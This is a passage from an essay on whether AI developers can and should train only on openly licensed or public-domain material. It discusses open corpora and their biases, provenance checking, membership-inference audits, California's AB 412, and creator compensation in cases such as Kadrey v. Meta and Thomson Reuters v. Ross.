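Other projects restrict only part of their training. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) explains that the developers of GPT-NL, a model designed mainly for Dutch, combined a public collection of permissively licensed text with private material that publishers and others had licensed specifically to them. This satisfies premise 1 wherever the private licensors represent the creators, though outsiders can't inspect the private part. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports that using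 only permissively licensed articles to adapt a model to medical research lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. However, the model it adapted was a Qwen3 model, which had already learned mostly from other text.

None of these models competes with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The two Comma models still appear to be the largest trained only on open text, and they perform like small models from 2023. Nobody has yet produced a leading model this way, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim that it is impossible. But the evidence doesn't prove that claim, because nobody has spent anything close to a leading developer's budget on trying.

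Premise 3 is therefore true for some purposes, such as writing short programs, answering questions about science and searching archives, but false if a useful model has to be about as good as the ones people already use. The argument for open-only training assumes that developers should avoid wronging people when they reasonably can, and a developer could say that giving up several years of progress is not reasonable. But people can't usually take what belongs to others just because it would be very useful to them, and a developer that needs recent novels or newspapers could try to buy permission first.

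### Image and video generators

Image generators trained on licensed work have come closer than language models to matching products built on unlicensed work. One reason is that a few stock-photo agencies hold rights to hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, so developers can license many at once, whereas no agency represents bloggers in the same way.

Adobe says it trained the first version of its Firefly image generator on pictures from its own stock library, openly licensed works and public-domain material. It presents Firefly as safe for businesses to use and makes similar promises about its video generator. But Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the training images came from AI generators, including Midjourney, because contributors had uploaded them to the library. The AI-written text in MixtureVitae raises the same difficulty.

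A *Weekly take* column in the trade magazine Managing IP disputes the claim that AI companies need free use of protected work, citing tools from Getty Images and Nvidia that rely on fully licensed pictures. Moonvalley says that it trained its video generator, Marey, only on licensed footage. These products are evidence that training with permission can work commercially. They are weaker evidence for training only on open material, since much of their material comes from private contracts and a small developer couldn't obtain it on the same terms.

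The best test with open pictures is CommonCanvas, which Aaron Gokaslan and colleagues described in 2023. They collected about 70 million photographs under Creative Commons licences, around 3% of the number used for Stable Diffusion 2, and trained an image generator of similar design. Human raters scored the largest model about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2. Open data seems to work better for pictures than for text, at least for image generators of that period.

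CommonCanvas has two weaknesses as support for premise 3. Only about 25 million of the photographs allow commercial use, so most would not count as open. Few had usable captions, which an image generator needs to connect words with pictures, so the team had an existing AI model write them. That model had trained on pictures from the web without permission. A strictly open project would need captions written by people or by a model trained only on open material.

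### Whose writing an open collection contains

Open collections mostly contain the writing of people who had a reason to choose an open licence, never had copyright, or died long ago. Programmers, scientists, officials and Wikipedia editors are well represented. Funders' rules account for much of the open science, so its subjects reflect what gets funded. Of the roughly six million papers in the Common Pile's largest scientific source, about 2.4 million concern medicine and fewer than 30,000 concern philosophy.

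Openly licensed news is scarce. The cleaned Common Pile contains about 127,000 news articles (0.3 gigabytes) from the few outlets that use CC BY or CC BY-SA. These include Global Voices, a network of volunteer writers; Meduza, a Russian outlet in exile; and Tasnim, an Iranian agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guards. Most large newspapers are absent because they sell their articles. Outlets that want to spread a message have a stronger motive to give their work away, so a rule that admits only openly licensed news may favour governments and campaigners.

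Public-domain and openly licensed text contains fewer recipes, match reports, product reviews and diaries than their place in ordinary life would suggest. This is probably why the Comma models do badly on HellaSwag. It also affects anyone who asks a chatbot how to unblock a sink or comfort a friend, because people have mostly written down that knowledge in places without a licence notice.

The Common Pile is almost entirely in English because its team filtered out most text in other languages. In Common Corpus, English makes up nearly half the tokens, followed by French and German. Langlais and colleagues count 36 billion tokens of Latin and 2.2 billion of Chinese. Hindi has about 460 million tokens, barely more than Welsh, though Hindi has several hundred million speakers and Welsh has fewer than a million. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has more than twice as many tokens as Hindi,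 probably because a bot wrote most of the Cebuano Wikipedia. These numbers reflect which libraries have scanned their books and which governments publish in several languages, and have little to do with how many people might use a model.

Much of Common Corpus comes from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when respectable books and newspapers routinely described women, colonised peoples and disabled people in terms that few would now accept. Langlais and colleagues warn that a model trained on these texts would reproduce harmful language. They built a program called Celadon to find such passages and trained it on two million samples that an AI model had labelled.

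Such a filter can catch slurs, but it can't supply a missing point of view. An 1880s newspaper report on India may contain no offensive words and still quote only British officials. Old books also contain medical advice that doctors abandoned long ago. Modern books under copyright are mostly absent, so a model can learn a great deal about 1890 and 2020 but much less about how people wrote in 1970.

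Scanning also introduces errors, because the software that converts page images into text often misreads worn type. Langlais and colleagues corrected some of these errors with OCRonos, a program based on Meta's Llama 3. On badly damaged pages, OCRonos can rewrite the text rather than restore it, so some of the "old" text in Common Corpus may come partly from a modern model trained on the web.

### Bias and easily available data

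*How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem* (2018), by the law professor Amanda Levendowski, makes the classic argument that such gaps are an ethical problem. She argues that copyright makes much of the best material risky to use, so developers turn to "biased, low-friction data", which is easy to get and carries little legal risk. One of her examples is the large email archive of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after a fraud. Researchers used it widely because a federal regulator had made it public, though the staff of one Texas company are a poor sample of how people write. She also points to public-domain books, which reflect the prejudices of their time, and to Wikipedia, whose editors are mostly men. She proposes that courts treat training as fair use, so that developers can choose more representative material.

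If she is right, open-only training would disadvantage people who are not party to the dispute between creators and developers. A developer that follows the rule would, on principle, have to use the kind of data she warned against. The resulting model would work better for users whose lives resemble those of nineteenth-century authors or present-day programmers than for everyone else.

Experience since 2018 has weakened part of this argument. Developers have now trained on most of the public web, and that text is not representative either. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that younger men write a disproportionate share of ordinary training text, and that some hateful and pornographic pages get through the filters. Wider access lets developers balance their data but doesn't require them to. Both kinds of collection are therefore skewed, but the bias of an open one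 is easier to study. Anyone can count the Hindi tokens in Common Corpus because its compilers published the data, whereas most companies that sell AI models publish no comparable breakdown.

Levendowski's remedy also relies on the interests of under-represented groups to justify using their work without asking, and some members of those groups object. The queer artists who compared image generators to theft did not want developers to include them for the sake of balance. The Passamaquoddy have set their own terms for the use of their recordings. A developer that wants to train its model on more material about a community could invite its members to contribute, or pay them for their work. Either would be slower than crawling, and paying would suit large companies better than small ones.

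This reply doesn't help readers whose languages are missing for other reasons. Someone who wants medical advice in Hindi may not object to AI training, and most Hindi writers have never been asked about it. She can use another company's model if one developer decides to train only on open material. But if a law imposed that restriction on every developer now, she might have no good model in her language until someone had digitised, licensed or commissioned far more Hindi text. The gaps in open collections are therefore a much stronger objection to such a law than to one developer's decision.

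## Checking and enforcing a restriction to open material

According to Premise 4, developers can train only on open material, and outsiders can check whether they have. Both depend on provenance, the record of where each training document came from and what terms apply to it.

To establish provenance, a developer has to find out who owns the copyright in a document, whether the owner chose the licence or somebody else attached it, and whether the licence covers the whole text. The developer should save the answers with a dated copy of the licence notice. This is easy for Wikipedia, where every contributor accepts the same licence. But a training collection holds millions of documents from many places, so software has to do most of the checking. Software can read a licence notice but can't find out whether the person who posted it had the right to do so.

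### Where provenance fails

Licence laundering is the hardest problem to detect. If someone uploads another company's documentary to YouTube and marks it CC BY, a crawler will record the video as openly licensed. The uploader had no right to grant the licence, but nothing in the file shows this.

Kandpal and colleagues dealt with the problem by judging sources instead of single documents. They admitted a source to the Common Pile only if they were confident that copyright owners had supplied the licence information themselves. They left out OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly papers, because its licence listings contain known errors. They also left out YouTube Commons, a set of transcripts of videos that uploaders had marked CC BY, and a copy of the discussion site Hacker News from the dataset-sharing site Kaggle, since Hacker News comments have no open licence. Among other teams' datasets,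 Common Corpus draws on OpenAlex, and the Open License Corpus includes Hacker News conversations. Common Corpus also lacks full licence information for some of its documents, which makes mistakes harder to find later.

The licence on a collection can mislead developers about the text inside it. Dolma, FineWeb and TxT360 are large web collections that all carry the ODC-By licence, so a developer who searched for datasets by licence would find all three and might mistake trillions of tokens of ordinary web pages for openly licensed text.

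According to Baack and colleagues, no automated method can determine which item on a web page a Creative Commons notice covers, so the Common Pile team had to check websites by hand.

Open documents may also quote protected ones. An American government report is in the public domain, but a passage it quotes from a recent book is not. Short quotations are probably harmless, since writers generally accept that others will quote them, and removing them all would damage the reports. Reprinting a whole article is more serious, and a filter that checks only the report's status will miss the article.

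The Common Pile's records date from late 2024, and some owners may also have changed their licences since then. Permission given under a Creative Commons licence continues after such a change, but the developer has to prove that it was given, and the live page no longer shows it.

At a conference panel published as *A Thousand Times No* (Rendle, Archer and colleagues, 2025), the lawyer Thomas Sullivan described copyright owners' worry that the information attached to a work may disappear as people copy it from site to site. Open works lose their notices in the same way, and a cautious developer will then exclude them unnecessarily. Records for old American books are also poor. Volunteers and companies have turned most of the copyright renewal forms into digital text, but matching a renewal to the original registration is difficult, partly because the Copyright Office changed its numbering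 system several times.

Even a low error rate leaves many mistakes in a large collection. Common Corpus has about 2 trillion tokens. If 0.1% of them came from mislabelled documents, that would be 2 billion tokens, or 20,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the true rate could be much higher. An auditor could estimate it by checking a random sample. If she found no mislabelled documents among 3,000, she could be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all the documents were mislabelled. At ten minutes a document, this would take 500 hours, and she would still miss any laundering she couldn't recognise.

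Twenty thousand books is a lot, but Anthropic knowingly downloaded about 350 times as many from pirate libraries. A compiler who takes reasonable care, publishes the sources and removes works when their owners complain treats authors very differently. Similarly, someone who buys a stolen bicycle from an honest-looking shop isn't a thief, but should give the bicycle back. A developer can't easily give back a book, because deleting it from the dataset doesn't remove its influence from a finished model, and few developers would retrain a model to satisfy one author. Developers can therefore keep to open material only in the sense of taking reasonable care, which is all that most moral rules require.

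### Indirect use of unlicensed work

A developer can leave out every unlicensed document and still benefit from a model trained on unlicensed work. Someone could use a model trained on pirated novels to write a million short stories, then release them as open data. The stories might all be new, but the model learned to write them from the novels. A developer could also use such a model to paraphrase a protected textbook chapter by chapter, and a search for copies of the textbook would find nothing.

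The Common Pile team avoided AI-written text for reasons of this kind, but they used other people's models as tools. They transcribed more than 470,000 hours of YouTube video with Whisper, a speech-recognition program that OpenAI trained on audio from the web. They removed low-quality web pages with a filter adapted from another project, and badly scanned pages with word statistics from a very large collection of ordinary web text. They were stricter about the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and trained their own on open text so that the whole modelling process would be based on open data.

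These tools seem less objectionable than synthetic text because they add little of their own. Whisper transcribes words that the speaker has openly licensed, and a filter only chooses among documents that are already open. Synthetic text passes on to the new model what the old one learned from unlicensed work. Someone who accepts premise 1 in its strictest form might still object to Whisper, since its makers collected the audio without asking. But if using any product of a wrong were itself a wrong of the same kind, hardly anyone could use a computer without doing wrong. A reasonable rule would exclude tools that supply content and require developers to disclose any others they use.

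Fairly Trained has stricter rules. Ed Newton-Rex, formerly a vice president at the AI company Stability AI, launched the organisation in January 2024, as Berg reported in *Nonprofit Launches Certification For Non-Infringing AI Models* (2024). Fairly Trained's *Licensed Model Certification* holds any outside model that a developer uses, and any model that generates the developer's synthetic data, to the same requirements as the developer's own model. Read literally, these rules would exclude a model that relied on Whisper.

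### Certification and public summaries

To get Fairly Trained's certificate, a developer must show that all its training data is contractually licensed for training, openly licensed, in the public domain worldwide, or its own property. An Agatha Christie novel that is in the public domain only in the United States wouldn't qualify. The developer must also have a thorough process for checking rights and for recording what went into each model. It then sends a written submission, answers questions and pays between $500 and $6,000 a year, depending on its revenue. Fairly Trained reconsiders each certificate annually.

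The certificate requires a developer to state its sources to someone who knows what to ask, and a company caught lying would lose the certificate and its reputation. But the published procedure relies on written answers, and $6,000 would not pay for an inspection of trillions of tokens. Models trained on material licensed for a fee can also be certified, so the certificate doesn't show that a model used only open material.

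The EU and California require developers to disclose some details of their training data, whether or not they restrict themselves to open material. The EU requires a summary of training content that gives broad categories and sizes. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a high-level description of their datasets, including the sources, any synthetic data, whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether it includes copyrighted works or is entirely in the public domain. These questions are poorly suited to open-only training. Wikipedia is openly licensed but still under copyright, so a developer that included it in a purely open dataset would give the same answer about copyright as one that had scraped the whole web.

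Neither rule lets a novelist find out whether a developer used her book. Outsiders also have little means of confirming what developers disclose, as Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. A model can memorise a passage without ever repeating it to a user, and the same passage may appear in several sources. The paper distinguishes between checking that a developer used the data it disclosed and checking that it disclosed all the data it used. The second is very difficult unless the checker already knows which texts to look for. It is the one that matters here, though, since a claim to have used only open material is mostly a claim about what the developer did not use.

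### Testing the model for a particular text

Someone looking for a particular text can test whether a model was trained on it. Models tend to predict text from their training set slightly better than other text, and membership tests use this difference to estimate whether a text was in the set. In the strongest tests, researchers train many comparison models of the same design, some with the text and some without it, and check which group the model being tested resembles.

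Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to measure how well tests can tell whether a text was in a model's training set. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a text from the training set than to one from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. When the models read each text once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the researchers halved the data and trained on it twice. Tests that don't need comparison models take less computation but often do no better than chance.

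*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) raises a more basic objection. To accuse a company fairly, an author must know how often the test would give a positive result for a company that hadn't used her book. That requires a version of the model trained without the book, which nobody outside the company can make. Some researchers instead run the test on texts written after the company finished collecting data, but newer texts differ in other ways, such as the events they mention. Comparing the book with the author's unpublished drafts doesn't solve the problem either, because reviewers and fans quote and discuss a published book, so a model may have learned its contents without training on the book itself.

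Publishers can add evidence to their text in advance that would later help show a model was trained on it. A newspaper could put a random nine-digit number in each article it posts, then test how predictable that number is to the model compared with the rest of the billion possible numbers. If the real number ranked among the 1,000 most predictable, the chance of this happening by luck would be at most one in a million. An author can also hide a statistical watermark in the text, or get the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. These methods give strong evidence, but adding a number or a watermark doesn't help with books that crawlers have already copied, and models reproduce only some of what they train on.

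Newer tests do better under some conditions. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, combine evidence from across a long document, because often only a few passages show signs of training. They report reliable results on books and scientific papers. However, their book test, BookTection, compares books from before and after a model's training cutoff, so Zhang's objection about newer texts may apply. *Revealing Training Data Exposure in Vision Language Large Models via Parameter Gradients* (2026) examines how a model's internal numbers would change in response to a picture and its caption. Its method reached an AUC of 0.93 for data that developers had used to adapt a finished model, but it requires the model itself, which the companies that sell the leading models don't provide.

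*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns that even a good test becomes risky when many people use it. If 10,000 authors run a test that wrongly implicates a company 1% of the time, about 100 will get a false positive. The survey adds that such a test can show only that a work was in the dataset, not that the developer lacked permission. This second limit matters less for open-only training. A company that buys licences can explain why its dataset contains text from a recent novel, but a company that claims to use only open material can't, unless the text was quoted in other material it used.

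### AB 412 and the argument over record-keeping

Since testing from outside is unreliable, some legislators have tried to make developers search their own data. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) observed that under AB 2013 an author can find out whether a developer used a specific work only by suing, which most artists can't afford. AB 412 would have given copyright owners the right to find out from the developer. Until June 2026, the bill would also have required developers to keep a list of the registered works they had trained on.

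The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, called this impossible. EFF (2026) wrote that nobody can search the Copyright Office's records automatically and in bulk. An owner may register a work after the developer has searched, and may register photographs or newsletters in groups with little information about each item. A website may hold millions of posts with no reliable sign of who owns them. EFF said large companies could pay people to try, but small developers could not.

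Rights holders replied at a Senate hearing on June 8, transcribed in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* (2026). Tim Friedlander of the National Association of Voice Actors said that aircraft makers track billions of parts, so AI companies could track their data. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, testified that software for finding duplicate and near-duplicate files dates from 1993 and is now a standard product. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, answered that a method loose enough to recognise altered copies will also produce false matches, and that no single method works for text, music and pictures.

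The two sides were partly discussing different tasks. A developer can use Zhao's software to check whether a song that its owner submits is in the dataset, but not to find out who owns the other ten million songs. Aircraft parts are easier to track because each arrives with paperwork from its maker. EFF was therefore right about the list, and Zhao was largely right about answering requests.

The senators ended up near this position. At the hearing, the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, accepted amendments that removed the list. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), owners would have supplied their own registration numbers. Developers would have had 30 days to search their datasets, including for cropped or reformatted copies, and report what they found. Owners could have sued for $1,000 per day of delay after giving the developer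 another 30 days to comply. The bill covered only registered works and certain old recordings, so a typical blogger would have gained nothing. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on August 13, according to its *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026). The *Legislative Update* from CSAC, the association of California's counties, describes bills that stalled at that stage as effectively dead for the session.

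EFF's objection has less force against open-only training than against AB 412. Listing every owner requires a developer to identify the author of each forum post, but a developer restricted to open material can skip any post whose status it can't establish, though it loses some usable text.

Small teams can also keep track of their documents. In *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, G and Kezendirane (2026) describe a Tamil language model that they built for about $13,900, including the cost of an earlier version. They kept an inventory of every document used in pretraining to check whether their test questions overlapped with it. The inventory records contents rather than rights, and much of the text came from ordinary web collections, so it doesn't show that a small team can do the harder job of checking rights.

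### A verifiable record of training

Under a law like AB 412, an author would still have to trust the developer's answer. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, propose a way to reduce the need for that trust. While a model trains, a second program records a short fingerprint of the model before and after each step, along with a fingerprint of the text used in that step. It signs every entry together with the one before it, so nobody can change an entry without breaking the chain. It also reruns randomly chosen steps to check that training the earlier model on the declared text produces the later one. An outsider who trusts the starting point can then follow the chain to the finished model. If the developer had secretly added a batch of novels, the chain would probably have a gap or a step that didn't rerun correctly.

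Liu and Sharma tested this on models with up to 2 billion parameters, which are far smaller than leading models. Training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The practical version assumes that the developer can't tamper with the sealed program that signs the entries. The record shows which texts were used, but not who owned them. If the developer also publishes the dataset, anyone can examine the licences, and the record shows that nothing else was used. Outsiders can therefore check a developer that wants to be checked, but they have only weak tests and lawsuits if a developer keeps its data secret.

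### The cost of keeping to the rule

Most developers have little reason to invite such checks. A developer that keeps to open data accepts slower collection and a weaker model, while a competitor that scrapes everything avoids both and may never be held accountable. Some companies have tried asking permission and given up. The California Senate Judiciary Committee recounts that Meta tried to license books from several publishers, found it harder than expected and turned to pirate libraries.

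A penalty deters scraping only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds the gain. If unlicensed text would earn a company an extra $500 million and the company has a one-in-five chance of having to pay, the penalty must exceed $2.5 billion. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement was for pirating books, a charge that a company scraping free web pages doesn't face. EFF counters that owners have filed more than 100 copyright lawsuits against AI companies in the United States, and that judges have sometimes drawn inferences against a company when it was unclear what data it had used. These risks give companies some reason to be careful, mostly with work whose owners can afford to sue.

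Developers that scrape the web are also better off keeping quiet about it. Baack and colleagues list lawsuits among the reasons that companies now say less about their data, and copyright complaints forced the withdrawal of the Pile, an earlier collection that its makers had published. Developers of open datasets don't have this problem, since they can publish everything they use.

A rule that rewarded developers for publishing their training data would favour those who use open material. AB 412 would have exempted any model trained only on datasets that anyone can download free, which includes the Comma models. But it would also have exempted a model trained on FineWeb, whose pages nobody has licensed. Without such a rule, the main reward for using open data comes from customers who worry about lawsuits or care about creators, and they will pay extra only if they believe the developer's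 claim to have used only open data.

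## Payment to creators and competition with their work

Suppose a developer can prove that it trained an image generator entirely on open material. It has not copied the work of illustrators who never licensed it, but those illustrators earn nothing from the generator, and art directors may now use it instead of hiring them. Premise 5 holds that open-only training leaves no wrong to creators comparable to training on their work without permission. Its truth depends on whether a developer wrongs people by competing with them without paying them.

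### An illustrator's losses

An illustrator who earns $40,000 a year might have 500 pictures online. If a company trained on 500 million pictures, including hers, and paid $100 million to their owners at an equal rate per picture, each picture would earn 20 cents and she would get $100. A company that trained only on open material would leave her pictures out and pay her nothing.

If some of her clients start generating pictures instead of commissioning them, and her income falls by 10%, she loses $4,000 whichever company's generator they use. Her payment from the pool reduces the loss to $3,900. The numbers are invented, but the payment would have to be far larger to make much difference. To cover her loss with equal shares, the company would have to pay $8 a picture, or $4 billion in all. She would lose another $4,000 the next year, when the company might pay nothing.

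The example assumes that both generators take the same amount of work from her. If the open-only generator were worse, some clients would come back. If her income fell by less than 9.75% instead of 10%, she would be better off with open-only training than with the $100. For an illustrator who cares only about money, the quality of open models therefore matters more than the size of the pool. The evidence on pictures isn't encouraging for her, since human raters scored CommonCanvas, which was trained on Creative Commons photographs, about as highly as Stable Diffusion 2. A weaker generator also helps her only if clients can't get a stronger one elsewhere, so a single developer's decision to train only on open material would do almost nothing for her income.

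### Goetze's distributive objection

Goetze's *AI Art is Theft* contains an argument about lost work that is separate from its charge of labour theft. Locke thought people could take resources from the common stock only if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Copying a picture uses nothing up, so Goetze doesn't apply this condition directly, but takes from it the idea that fairness limits what people may gain from shared resources. Goetze then turns to the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a society should distribute goods such as income, opportunity and the bases of self-respect equally, unless an unequal distribution benefits the least favoured.

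Goetze thinks image generators fail this test because they take opportunities from artists, many of whom were already badly off, while the benefits go to companies such as Google and Microsoft. Much animation and game art, for instance, comes from low-paid workers in East Asia.

Several writers have suggested paying artists royalties when developers train on their work. Goetze replies that the unjust distribution of opportunities would persist, because it results from the speed and scale of the technology. A generator draws on hundreds of millions of pictures at once and produces new ones rapidly, while a human artist uses a limited number of references and works fairly slowly. Even a very large royalty might not answer this objection. A payment of $4,000 in royalties would restore the illustrator's old income, but she would still have fewer chances to earn a living by drawing.

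A generator's speed and scale don't depend on who owned its training pictures, so the objection also applies to training only on open works. This casts doubt on Goetze's own remark that an older type of generator would avoid the ethical faults if its developers used a smaller set of public-domain or permitted works. Training it that way would respect artists' consent, but the generator would avoid the distributive fault only if it was too weak to take anyone's commissions.

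### Whether competition wrongs anyone

The obvious reply is that competition by itself wrongs no one. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people who lose a fair contest for a job or a customer have no legal or moral right to protection from the disappointment. He thought society should step in only when the winner used means such as fraud or force.

Photography, which Goetze discusses, is a useful comparison. Baudelaire called it art's "most mortal enemy", and photographs did largely displace paintings, which became a luxury. Few people now think that photographers wronged painters, who had no right to keep their customers. A developer who trains a generator only on works that nobody owns or that their owners have released is in much the same position as the photographers, and customers are free to choose its product or not.

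Goetze argues that earlier automation mostly took over dull, dirty or dangerous tasks, whereas image generators could replace the practice of visual art, which is one of the things that make life worth living. Losing that practice would be serious, but people still paint long after photography took over most portraits, and they can draw without clients. The generators mainly threaten artists' ability to earn a living from art. A society may have good reason to prevent this, but it doesn't follow that a developer owes any particular illustrator her commissions.

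Rawls's principle doesn't show that either. He meant it for a society's main institutions, such as its tax system and property law. A distribution can be unjust even if no single person has wronged another, and the usual remedies are taxes and public spending. The principle also concerns the least favoured people in society as a whole, while Goetze applies it to the least well off within creative work. A small charity or a self-published writer who can't afford an illustrator gains from cheap pictures, and Goetze doesn't weigh these gains against the artists' losses.

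Some illustrators complain more specifically that a company used their own pictures to take their clients. Even giovanh, who defends unlicensed training, considers this a real grievance. Open-only training removes it, because the generator learned from other people's work. The illustrator has then lost work to a competitor, perhaps in an unjust economy, but the developer hasn't done to her what premise 1 describes. So premise 5 holds if "wrong" has its strict meaning. This gives the illustrator little comfort, because she still loses $4,000, and open-only training removes only a wrong for which the pool would have paid her $100.

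### Market dilution in Kadrey v. Meta

Courts consider competition in copyright cases under the fourth fair-use factor, the effect on the market for the original work. Judge Chhabria discussed this at length in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), where he considered three kinds of harm that authors might suffer.

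A model might reproduce authors' books, so that people read the copies instead. This hadn't happened to the authors who sued Meta. Neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to extract the text.

Authors might also lose the fees that developers would have paid for training licences. The authors relied mainly on this argument, and Chhabria rejected it as circular. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee, so if the missing fee counted as harm, the owner would win this factor every time. Chhabria held that courts can't count lost fees when the use is transformative.

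He found the third kind of harm, market dilution, much more convincing. People can use a model to produce large numbers of books that copy nothing but still compete with the books in its training data. Buyers may choose the new books or never notice the old ones.

Chhabria expected competition from AI-generated writing to hurt some works more than others. He doubted that generated books would take many sales from Agatha Christie, but thought they might keep the next Agatha Christie from selling enough to continue writing. News articles and gardening books seemed especially vulnerable because readers mostly want the information. Romance and spy novels might suffer too. Memoirs seemed less vulnerable because people generally read them for their author.

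Meta argued that only infringing outputs could count as harm, and that competition from outputs that don't infringe was legitimate. Chhabria replied that a reader who buys a generated romance instead of a novelist's has still replaced one with the other. Courts could ignore this kind of loss in earlier fair-use cases because those cases typically involved a single new work, which couldn't do much damage, while a language model can generate millions.

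But the authors had barely raised the point. Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books in the short period the study covered. The authors offered no figures in reply. They hadn't shown that Llama could write whole books, that such books competed with theirs, or how many sales they would lose. They also hadn't compared Llama with a model trained without their books.

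Sag, whose earlier article Chhabria cited and disagreed with, argues that individual owners' rights are a poor fit for a harm that is collective and speculative. A romance novelist may well lose sales to generated novels, but she would almost certainly lose as many if Meta had left out only her books, so copying her work did not cause her loss in any obvious way. Chhabria could answer that under the fourth factor, a court considers what would happen if copying like Meta's became widespread, so it needn't consider each book alone. That seems to be the right reading of the factor, but it means that a novelist wins because of what the company did to thousands of others, and her own book hardly matters.

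Authors Alliance, a nonprofit for writers who want their work widely read, also opposes the theory. According to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026), the group has told the court in the OpenAI case that "a legal rule does not stay attached to the technology that prompted it." If lawful competing books count as harm, established novelists might have an argument against a scholar who copies 5,000 detective novels to study their plots, then publishes a guide that helps thousands of beginners write better ones. Chhabria's emphasis on the number of works a model can generate would probably protect her, though courts would have to decide how many competing books are too many.

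### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first American appeals court to decide a copyright case about AI training. Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) upheld a ruling that ROSS, a legal-research company, had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and could not rely on fair use. Headnotes are short summaries of the points of law in a judge's opinion. Editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal-research service, write them and link each one to the passage it summarises.

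Three students from the University of Toronto founded ROSS to build a search engine that would let lawyers ask ordinary legal questions and get back passages from about ten million judicial opinions, none of them under copyright. To teach it which passages answered which questions, ROSS hired a contractor that wrote about 25,000 memos, each with one question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant. The contractor's staff turned thousands of headnotes into questions, and the "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote.

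ROSS advertised against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms switched. ROSS closed its service in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit.

*Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, by the AI-governance writer Markus Brinsa (2026), describes the court's fair use analysis. ROSS argued that it had used the headnotes for a new purpose because its customers never saw them. The court looked instead at the purpose of the finished product. Westlaw and ROSS both used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, which made ROSS's use "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from the free opinions but used headnotes because they were quicker. The court rejected this excuse because "ease is not a justification for copying". It also found market harm because ROSS was building a substitute for Westlaw.

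The lower court had gone further in February 2025. According to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), Judge Stephanos Bibas found that the copying affected both Thomson Reuters' research business and its right to sell its data for training. Four months later, Chhabria refused to count lost sales of training data as a harm. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because Chhabria's objection applied to transformative uses, and the courts in the ROSS case did not think ROSS's use was transformative.

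Montgomery-Reeves pointed out that ROSS's AI was "not a generative AI", because it returned existing passages and created no new expression. The court took care to make this clear, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, though copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning on generative AI very soon. The decision will probably help newspapers more than novelists, because a company that trains on news reports to sell news summaries somewhat resembles ROSS, while a general chatbot does many things unrelated to replacing novels.

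### When the developer has copied nothing protected

Neither line of reasoning helps a creator whose work the developer never copied. Fair use is a defence to a claim of copying. If the training set contains only public-domain works and openly licensed works used within their terms, rights holders have no such claim, so a court never considers market harm.

ROSS was nearly a test of this. It already had the ten million opinions. If its contractor had written every question from them, the memos would have taken longer to write, but ROSS could have built much the same search engine and advertised it to the same law firms. Westlaw would have lost those customers and had no copyright claim.

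Under Chhabria's measure, competition from an open-only model also doesn't count as harm. He wrote that courts should compare the actual market with one in which developers had trained their models without copyrighted books, not one without language models. Open-only models would exist in the comparison market, so the competition they create is part of the baseline. He acknowledged that a model trained on public-domain works might still produce large numbers of competing books, but presumed that it would lag well behind.

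Under his comparison, if the illustrator loses $4,000 to a generator trained on her pictures and others like them, but would have lost $3,000 to one trained only on open material, the copying has cost her $1,000. If she would have lost $4,000 either way, it has cost her nothing. So the better open-only models become, the harder it gets for creators to prove dilution, even against companies that copied their work. At present this should worry illustrators more than novelists, because open-only image generators have come closer to matching their rivals than open-only language models have.

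Chhabria also expected open material to affect what companies would pay. He thought a developer that lost its fair-use defence would usually buy licences, and that switching to public-domain works instead would suggest it needed the copyrighted ones less than it had said. A developer has no reason to pay more for a novel than the value it adds to a model that already has the open material, so improvements in open collections lower what some creators could charge.

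### Ways of paying creators

Creators could still get money from AI companies through licences or lawsuit settlements. A legislature could create a "learnright", a new right requiring developers to get permission to train on a work. It could also impose a levy, a compulsory charge that funds payments to creators as a group. The levy could apply to the copying or to companies' income from AI, but only a levy on income would cover a developer that trained solely on open material.

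| Way of paying | What sets the amount | Example | Would an open-only developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid licence | Negotiation | Meta discussed spending up to $100 million | No |
| Bartz settlement | A deal to end a lawsuit over pirated books | About $3,000 per book, once | No |
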